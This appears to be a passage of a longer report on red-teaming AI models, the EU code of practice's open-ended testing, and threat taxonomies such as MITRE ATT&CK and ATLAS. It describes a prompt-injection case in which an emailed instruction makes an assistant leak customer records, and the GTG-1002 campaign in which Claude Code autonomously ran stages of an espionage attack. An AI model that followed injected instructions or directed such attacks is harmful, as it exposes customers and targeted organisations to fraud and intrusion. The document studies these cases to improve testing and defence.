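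It would also help to count how often the accountants repeated the engineers' findings. If nine of the accountants' ten findings were new, the two groups barely overlapped, and a group from another field would probably find more. If the accountants reported 40 kinds of misuse and only nine were new, they independently rediscovered 31 of the engineers' 41, which is better evidence that the search covered what both groups could find.

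A sensible rule would be to keep red-teaming until two rounds in a row, each with people from a new field, find no new kind of serious misuse. The organisers should use the same categories and the same version of the model throughout. If the model changes, a fall in findings could mean that developers fixed problems between rounds. Even with these controls, the results will cover only the fields they tried.

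### Whether red-teaming is mainly for reassurance

Feffer and colleagues cite a survey in which 98% of respondents agreed that companies trying to build human-level AI should have outsiders red-team powerful models before deploying them, but they argue that people don't agree on what red-teaming means. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, defined it as a structured effort to find flaws in an AI system, often in a controlled environment, but didn't specify which flaws to look for, who should look for them or what should happen afterwards.

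Feffer and colleagues reviewed six red-teaming exercises, which differed in their goals, participants and resources. Only three led to public examples of the harmful behaviour found. A company can therefore announce that it has red-teamed a model even if almost nobody can assess the exercise. Feffer and colleagues say that presenting red-teaming as an answer to every risk "verges on security theater". Their review covered only what companies had disclosed, and they accept that companies may do effective work in private.

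Microsoft's paper is partly a reply to this kind of scepticism. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe each finding in a standard way, listing the system, the person using it, the method, the weakness and the resulting harm. They distinguish red-teaming from scoring a model on a fixed set of questions. One of their eight lessons is that securing AI systems is never finished, so they are not offering red-teaming as proof of safety. But the paper's five case studies were selected from more than 80 operations, so readers can't use them to judge how often the team missed something. Microsoft's red team also only identifies risks, and other teams are responsible for fixing them.

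*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) emphasises that OpenAI has used outside testers since it launched DALL-E 2, an image generator, in 2022, and that governments and other AI companies have adopted the practice. Widespread use is not evidence that red-teaming works, though. The paper also quotes the executive order's definition of red-teaming, which Feffer and colleagues found too vague.

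*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) instead criticizes current efforts for focusing too narrowly on technical weaknesses in models. It treats red-teaming as a small part of the tools needed, and as an exercise in critical thinking that should involve more than technical staff. On this view, a company could follow a precise definition of red-teaming and still test for the wrong things.

Critics who want clearer definitions and researchers who want more freedom can both get most of what they want. Feffer and colleagues propose a list of questions for organisers to answer before, during and after an exercise, such as who took part, how long they had, what access they had to the model and who is responsible for fixing the problems. Answering these questions lets outsiders distinguish a two-hour event with volunteers from two months of work by specialists, without restricting what participants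 try.

### Turning a finding into a repeatable test

A finding is more useful once the company can check for it in every later model. Microsoft's team does this for unfamiliar harms, which existing benchmarks can't measure because their creators didn't have them in mind. In one operation, to explore whether a persuasive model could run scams, the team connected one to speech software and built a prototype that could talk with a victim without human help. This showed that the parts could work together, but not how many people would fall for the scam. Bullwinkel and colleagues say such exploration helps them define new categories of harm and build ways to measure them.

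Turning one striking conversation into a test takes several steps. Suppose a tester in the phone example gets the model to pressure a frightened person into staying on the line. The company first has to find out whether this happens regularly, because a model can answer the same request differently each time. If the behaviour occurs in 5% of attempts, the company would usually miss it with a single repeat, and would need about 60 repeats to be fairly sure of seeing it again.

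The company then varies the details to learn which ones matter. If the model behaves the same way whether it claims to be a bank, a hospital or a relative, a test that mentions only banks would be too narrow. Next, the company writes scoring rules, with examples of borderline cases, and checks that judges agree on them. The test should also include similar but legitimate calls, such as a nurse urging a patient to stay on the line until an ambulance arrives. Otherwise a model could pass by refusing to help anyone in distress.

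Developers may train a model on the test cases, so the company should hold some back. A pass shows only that the model no longer has this problem in the forms tested. Researchers would need an uplift trial to learn whether the original behaviour would have helped a real fraudster. The finding gives them a previously unspecified pathway to test.

### Open-ended testing in the EU code

The European Union now asks some developers to carry out this kind of search. The European Commission's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes a *Safety & Security Chapter* for providers of the most advanced models. The Commission released the code on 10 July 2025, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Companies can comply with the underlying law, the AI Act, in other ways. The Commission can enforce the relevant rules from 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's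 *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

Under Measure 3.2, companies that sign the code commit to including open-ended testing in their evaluations, aimed at "identifying unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". The measure lists red-teaming and human uplift studies only as examples of suitable methods, so a company could use other methods for the open-ended testing. It does not specify how varied the participants should be or when they may stop.

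The testing is also limited in scope, because it is part of analysing risks that the company has already identified. Every company must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model. Companies must also look for others, using sources such as past incidents and monitoring after release. But a company could search thoroughly for unexpected ways to carry out a cyberattack and never ask whether people might use its model for a kind of harm that nobody has listed.

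The code requires evaluation teams to combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk, and suggests qualifications such as a PhD or three years of relevant work. That expertise suits a team following a threat model. To bring in the accountants, a company would have to look beyond these qualifications or use some of the methods the code suggests for use after release, such as rewards for people who report problems and evaluations run by the wider community.

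The European Commission's code partly meets the critics' demands on disclosure. Companies must give the EU's AI Office at least five randomly chosen examples from each relevant evaluation, which makes it harder to show only the flattering ones. They must also give independent evaluators access to released models, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as no riskier than one already judged safe. Evaluators who follow the rules can publish what they find, and the company can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days.

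## Building, applying and revising threat taxonomies

A threat taxonomy is a system of categories for threat actors, methods, targets or harms. A company that runs trials, reviews its misuse records and invites red-teamers collects many cases described in different words. One team writes "voice-cloning scam" where another writes "phone impersonation". A taxonomy lets analysts give both cases the same name, count them together and compare one study with another. Analysts can also see which categories have no cases or tests, which is hard to see from a list.

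*A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems* (Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann, 2013) uses the example of mobile applications, where a gap in the taxonomy may point to a product nobody has built. A gap in a threat taxonomy is harder to interpret, because it may mean that nobody has attempted that kind of misuse, that nobody has looked for it, or that it cannot be done. Nickerson and colleagues also note that taxonomies, unlike theories, are not true or false. A taxonomy is judged by whether it helps people do a particular job, so one that suits a regulator may be of little use to an engineer.

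### Harms, methods and weaknesses

Suppose a criminal sends a company an email containing hidden instructions. The company's AI assistant reads the email, follows the instructions and sends back customer records, which the criminal uses to defraud the customers. Analysts could classify this incident by the harm, what the attacker did, or the weakness in the assistant.

The MIT AI Risk Repository is mainly a guide to harms, and only some of the risks it lists involve misuse. According to Zhang, its database collects more than 1,700 risks from published work and sorts them using two taxonomies, one by cause and the other by subject.

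MITRE ATT&CK is a taxonomy of attackers' methods. Its "tactics" are an attacker's immediate goals, such as getting into a network, and its "techniques" are ways to achieve them. MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains it, released version 20 on 13 October 2026. The part on company networks has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 more specific sub-techniques, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026).

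MITRE ATLAS has the same structure but covers attacks on AI systems. It is also a list of methods, but each method exploits a weakness in an AI system, so developers can use the list to decide what to fix. Version 5.4.0 has 16 tactics, 84 techniques and 42 case studies, according to *MITRE ATLAS*, a third-party reference page.

| Taxonomy | What it organises | Where the email incident would go |
|---|---|---|
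| MIT AI Risk Repository | Risks from AI, including accidents | Fraud and loss of privacy |
| MITRE ATT&CK | What attackers do to computer systems | Phishing and theft of data |
| MITRE ATLAS | Attacks on AI systems | Prompt injection (planting instructions that a model then follows) |

The wrong kind of taxonomy can hide important misuse. An analyst who looks only for attacks on AI systems, for example, would miss someone who asks a chatbot to write malicious software, because that person has not attacked an AI system.

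### How to build one

People building a taxonomy start by deciding what it is for and what they will count. Guru and colleagues studied 832 banned accounts, which Anthropic selected because their records were detailed enough. They found that 6.5% of the accounts had used Claude to move through a victim's network, but that this tactic made up only 0.7% of the actions they recorded. The share of accounts is better for estimating how many attackers use the tactic, while the share of actions is better for estimating how much of the recorded activity it makes up.

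Next, the builders collect cases and decide where the categories will come from. Nickerson and colleagues describe three approaches. Researchers can derive categories from cases (inductive), derive them from theory (deductive), or propose whatever seems sensible to them (intuitive). Nickerson and colleagues reviewed 73 papers that proposed taxonomies and found that work in their own field, information systems, had been largely ad hoc.

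In *Generative AI Misuse* (2024), Marchal, Xu and colleagues, mostly from Google, took their first categories from earlier publications and revised them while reading news reports of misuse. They found the reports with a tool that scans millions of websites and social media posts, and with keyword searches of news outlets and blogs. After removing duplicates and irrelevant reports, they had 191 cases from January 2023 to March 2024.

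Two of the researchers then independently assigned each case to categories and discussed disagreements until they reached a consensus. Discussion gives every case a final label, but it doesn't show whether two other people would have chosen the same one, which matters because some of the distinctions are fine. A fake recording in which a politician seems to speak to voters counts as "impersonation", while a fake photograph of the same politician counts as "appropriated likeness".

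Marchal and colleagues did not report how often the two coders agreed before their discussions. Even a high percentage can be misleading when a category is rare. Suppose two people sort 200 cases, and each puts 20 of them under "cyberattack". They agree on 180 cases, or 90%. But only 10 cases are on both lists, and each person chose 10 that the other did not. If they had assigned the labels at random in the same proportions, they would still have agreed on

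0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82% of cases.

Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

(0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44.

That is well below the recommended 0.70, so the builders should rewrite the definition of "cyberattack" and have the coders try again with new cases.

The last decision is when to stop. Nickerson and colleagues propose objective and subjective ending conditions. The objective ones are fairly easy to check. The builders have examined all the cases or a representative sample, and their last round of work did not lead them to add, merge or split any category. Every category contains at least one case, and none duplicates another. The subjective conditions require judgement about whether the taxonomy is:

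- concise enough for people to use
- robust, meaning that it separates cases that differ in important ways
- comprehensive, meaning that every case fits somewhere
- extendible, so that people can easily add to it
- explanatory, meaning that the categories help people understand a case

Some of these conditions need adjusting for threats. Removing every empty category would lose the gaps that make the taxonomy useful for planning tests. Builders can reasonably keep an empty category if they have grounds to expect that kind of misuse and they state that nobody has recorded it yet. Nobody can collect a representative sample of misuse, since some of it is invisible to every investigator. A round that adds no categories may therefore only show that the new cases came from the same sources as the old ones.

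### What news reports showed and missed

Marchal and colleagues divide misuse into exploiting what a model can do and attacking the model itself. They describe ten tactics for exploiting a model's capabilities, such as impersonation, forging evidence and running fake accounts. The paper's text gives eight tactics for attacking a model, but its table lists nine, including prompt injection and tampering with training data.

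Nearly nine in ten of the documented cases involved exploitation, and most of them required little technical skill. The largest group of cases involved imitating people. The most common goal was to influence public opinion, followed by making money and committing fraud.

The published counts make the contrast even sharper. A case could involve several tactics, and the researchers list 249 combinations of a tactic and a goal. Of these, 219 involve exploiting a model and 30 involve attacking one, but 28 of the 30 were demonstrations by researchers. Without research demonstrations on either side, exploitation accounts for 210 of the remaining 212, or 99%. (The paper gives influencing opinion as 27% of cases, but that figure is 66 of the 249 combinations, not a share of the 191 cases.)

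These figures describe misuse that reached the news. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that journalists favour sensational stories and that covert uses, such as disguising malicious code, may be underrepresented. Only 3 of the 249 combinations had a cyberattack as the goal. Hackers have every reason to hide that they got help with code, so their misuse may be less likely to reach the news than a fake video of a president, which is meant to be public.

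Later datasets from AI companies show that cyberattacks were scarce in the 2024 study mostly because of its sources. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) drew on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, and Guru and colleagues analysed 832 accounts from a single company. Both groups collected only cyber cases, so neither dataset shows that cyberattacks are more common than impersonation. Marchal and colleagues' published list of goals also has no category for developing weapons, a use of AI that Anthropic has since reported.

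The finding that misuse requires little skill has held up better, though in 2024 it mostly described simple misuse, such as faking a voice. Guru and colleagues found that an attacker's technical skill was only weakly correlated with the rest of their risk score (r = 0.28). Unskilled people can now get a model to do some of the skilled work, so an attacker's low skill is no longer a good reason to expect a simple attack.

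### Using a taxonomy to plan tests

A company worried about cyberattacks might distinguish four types of actor, six stages of an attack and three kinds of access to a model, which gives 4 × 6 × 3 = 72 combinations, or cells. The letters in the table show what the company has tested: P for a public chatbot, A for an agent with safeguards, and O for an open-weight model without safeguards.

| Actor | Research the target | Build tools | Break in | Spread | Steal data | Avoid detection |
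|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone beginner | P | P, A | P | – | – | – |
| Skilled individual | P | P, A | P | – | – | – |
| Criminal gang | – | O | – | – | – | – |
| State team | – | – | – | – | – | – |

The company has run tests in nine of the 72 cells, so its coverage is 12.5%. It could also truthfully say that it has tested three of the four actors, half of the stages and every kind of access, which sounds much better. The table is more informative than either description because it shows that the company has not tested what happens after a break-in.

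The 12.5% is not a share of the risk, since the cells differ enormously in how much harm they could produce. A rough estimate for one cell multiplies the number of attempts a year, the increase in the chance of success that the model causes, and the damage from each success. For beginners who build tools with a public chatbot, the company might guess

10,000 attempts × 0.1% × $5,000 = $50,000.

For gangs that use an open-weight model to spread through a network, it might guess

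200 attempts × 5% × $2 million = $20 million.

Both cells add ten successful attacks a year, but the second, which the company hasn't tested, adds 400 times as much damage. Testing nine cells might therefore have covered most of the risk if the company chose them well, but could have covered almost none of it if the company chose only the easiest.

Coverage can also understate what a company knows, because a result in one cell is often evidence about others. If an open-weight model without safeguards doesn't help a skilled gang avoid detection, the same model with safeguards probably won't either. But a cell counts as tested even if the test was a trial with eight people and a poor proxy task.

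To set priorities, the company needs to judge how severe the harm would be, how plausible it is that such an actor would try, and how good the existing evidence is. It could label the evidence for each cell using a scale like the one ATLAS has used since October 2025. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), ATLAS labels a technique "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and "realized" if a threat actor has used it in a real incident.

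| Cell | Severity | Plausibility | Evidence | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner, build tools, public chatbot | Low | High | Realized, and tested in a trial | Monitor for changes |
| Gang, spread, open-weight model | High | High | Demonstrated | Run a trial first |
| State team, avoid detection, open-weight model | High | Uncertain | None | Ask experts, then run a small study |
| State team, research the target, public chatbot | Low | Moderate | Realized | Leave until later |

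Tests are most valuable when their results could change what an AI company does. Strong evidence of a threat can therefore be a reason to stop testing and start defending against it. If criminals already use a technique successfully, another study showing that it works would add little, although the company might still need a trial to learn how much its own model contributes.

### When every case fits but something is missing

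In June 2026, Guru and colleagues reported that all 13,873 malicious actions they had recorded fitted a category in version 18 of ATT&CK. But they also found that ATT&CK had no technique identifier for the behaviour that made the most dangerous attackers such a threat. A coverage table would not have revealed this gap.

The clearest example was GTG-1002, the label Anthropic gave to the group behind an espionage campaign the company disrupted in November 2025. The group connected Claude Code to publicly available hacking tools and built software around it. The model then carried out successive stages of the attack, selecting its own next steps and which data to collect. The campaign compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. The group received the maximum risk score of 100.

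The group looked much less remarkable in ATT&CK. It had used 30 techniques across 13 of the 14 tactics, compared with 16 techniques for the median account, but dozens of medium-risk actors had comparable profiles, and several low-risk ones used more than 30 techniques. Across all the accounts, the correlation between breadth of techniques and risk score was only 0.27, so breadth accounted for about 7% of the variation in risk scores (0.27² ≈ 0.07).

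ATT&CK met Nickerson and colleagues' condition for being comprehensive here, but not their condition for being robust. Every action fitted a category, but the categories did not distinguish an attacker who asks a model for advice from one who lets the model run the operation.

The perfect fit is also weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers split each account's activity into separate actions, so a feature of the whole operation, such as who made the decisions, might never have been recorded as an action and tested for fit. Anthropic's explanation of why GTG-1002 was so dangerous also relies on its investigators' judgement of one case. The explanation is convincing, but the group's choice of targets must also have contributed to its score, since the score includes impact.

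### Adding a category, a dimension or a link

A new category is appropriate when attackers adopt an alternative to the existing ones. A new way to steal passwords, for example, belongs beside the old ways. Builders may also need to split a category that has become too broad. In April 2026, MITRE divided the tactic "Defense Evasion" into "Stealth" and "Defense Impairment" (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). Cyber Security 360's *MITRE ATT&CK v19* explains that the old tactic had accumulated more than 40 techniques with no common aim. Some attackers hide while security tools continue to work, and others disable the tools. The split is useful because defenders need a different response to each.

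A new dimension is better when a feature can accompany any existing category. Autonomy is such a feature, because a person or a model could direct almost any technique. Suppose analysts distinguish three levels: a person chooses each step, a person approves the model's choices, or the model acts alone. Writing a separate version of each technique for each level would turn 227 entries into 681. Recording autonomy as a dimension would add only three labels, which analysts could apply to every technique.

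Links between entries are useful when the danger comes from how actions are combined. Two attackers may both search a network and steal passwords, but one waits weeks between the two steps, while the other's agent uses the search results to choose which passwords to steal within seconds. Analysts could record the order of the steps, the time between them and whether the result of one determined the next. MITRE (2026) describes a knowledge graph for ATLAS, which stores the relations between entries as well as the entries themselves.

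Guru and colleagues ask for new "cross-cutting categories" in ATT&CK for autonomous behaviour and decision-making, and say that Anthropic is discussing this with MITRE. Their proposal is closer to adding a dimension, with links to show how techniques are chained, than to adding techniques. Version 20 of ATT&CK has since added techniques that involve AI, and a record of an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. New techniques help analysts describe what AI-assisted attackers do, but they would solve the GTG-1002 problem only if analysts could also use them to record how much of an operation the model directed.

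Adding dimensions to a taxonomy makes the task of testing look larger. If the company with 72 cells added three levels of autonomy, it would have 216 cells, and its nine tests would cover 4.2% of them. The company would know as much as before, and coverage would fall only because it had added a distinction it previously ignored. It should add the dimension only if it expects results to differ between levels.

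### From recorded attacks back to tests

The framework Rodriguez and colleagues developed at Google DeepMind shows how recorded cases can lead to new evaluations. They started with the 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI, Google's records of break-ins, and a public list of major cyber incidents. From these they chose seven typical attack chains, such as phishing and malware, based on how common and severe each was and how much AI might help carry it out.

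The researchers then looked for the stages that took the most time and money. Ten security experts at Google estimated how many working days and how much money it would take to repeat each stage of 13 past attacks, including the 2017 WannaCry ransomware outbreak. The estimates assumed a typical Google security expert working without AI. The researchers called a stage a bottleneck if it needed at least 10% of an attack's total resources.

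Preparing the tools for an attack took about 36% of the resources on average and was a bottleneck in nine of the 13 attacks. Researching the target took about 19% and was a bottleneck in seven. Installing software on the victim's system took only about 3%. On these averages, a model that halved the resources needed to prepare tools would reduce the total for an attack by 18%, while one that eliminated the resources needed for installation would reduce it by only 3%. Evaluators can therefore learn more about how much a model could change the resources an attack takes by testing whether it helps prepare tools than by testing whether it helps install software.

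These estimates are rough because only one or two experts made the original ones for each attack. Cost also doesn't fully capture difficulty. A stage might take an expert one afternoon but be impossible for a beginner, so a study of beginners could need a different set of bottlenecks.

Rodriguez and colleagues tested these skills with 50 unpublished hacking challenges. Gemini 2.0 Flash, now long out of date, solved 11, including only one of the 12 hardest. It succeeded in 40% of attempts at tasks involving avoiding detection or identification, but in only about 6% of attempts at tasks involving exploiting software flaws. Arranging the tests by attack stage let the researchers see that existing evaluations concentrated on exploiting flaws and often neglected evasion.

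The framework is meant to score how much a model reduces an attacker's costs. The published results are mainly success rates for a model working alone, which cannot show how much time a person would save by using it. An uplift trial could measure this by timing security professionals at the expensive stages with and without the model.

Researchers could likewise design a trial based on GTG-1002. They would randomly assign participants to a chatbot that only gives advice, an agent that needs approval for each step, or an agent that acts alone, and have them all attack the same simulated network. If the groups with agents did much better than the chatbot group, autonomy would deserve its own dimension in the taxonomy. If all three groups did equally well, researchers would need another explanation for GTG-1002's success.

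### The pull of past misuse

Critics object that categories built from old cases direct attention to old kinds of misuse. Zhang makes this point about ATT&CK and similar frameworks, which are based on previously observed behaviour. MITRE (2026) presents this basis as a strength, describing ATT&CK as "grounded in real-world observations".

Detection can reinforce the existing categories in a threat taxonomy. If a company improves its detectors only for the kinds of misuse it has already named, those kinds will make up a growing share of its records even if attackers have not changed their behaviour.

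Defenders of taxonomies can reply that analysts don't have to put every case in an existing category. Analysts can keep a category for cases that don't fit, record a plain description of each one, and look for patterns at fixed intervals. Regular revision is practical. MITRE released new versions of ATT&CK in April and October of both 2025 and 2026. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 211 techniques for company networks in April 2025, and the number had grown to 227 in October 2026. Builders can also include threats that nobody has carried out, as ATLAS does with its "feasible" techniques, and add findings from open-ended red-teaming.

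This reply is persuasive for misuse that clearly doesn't fit the taxonomy. But reviewing uncategorised cases would not have exposed the problem with GTG-1002, because there would have been none to review. Analysts also need to look for cases with similar codes but very different consequences. When one attacker using 30 techniques compromises governments and another using as many achieves little, analysts should ask investigators what distinguished the two and whether the taxonomy can record that difference.

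Frequent revision makes results from different years harder to compare. Guru and colleagues found "Defense Evasion" in the activity of 84.4% of accounts, but the current version of ATT&CK no longer has that tactic. To compare those accounts with newer ones, analysts would have to code them again under "Stealth" and "Defense Impairment". They can do that reliably only if they have kept descriptions of what the attackers did as well as the original codes.
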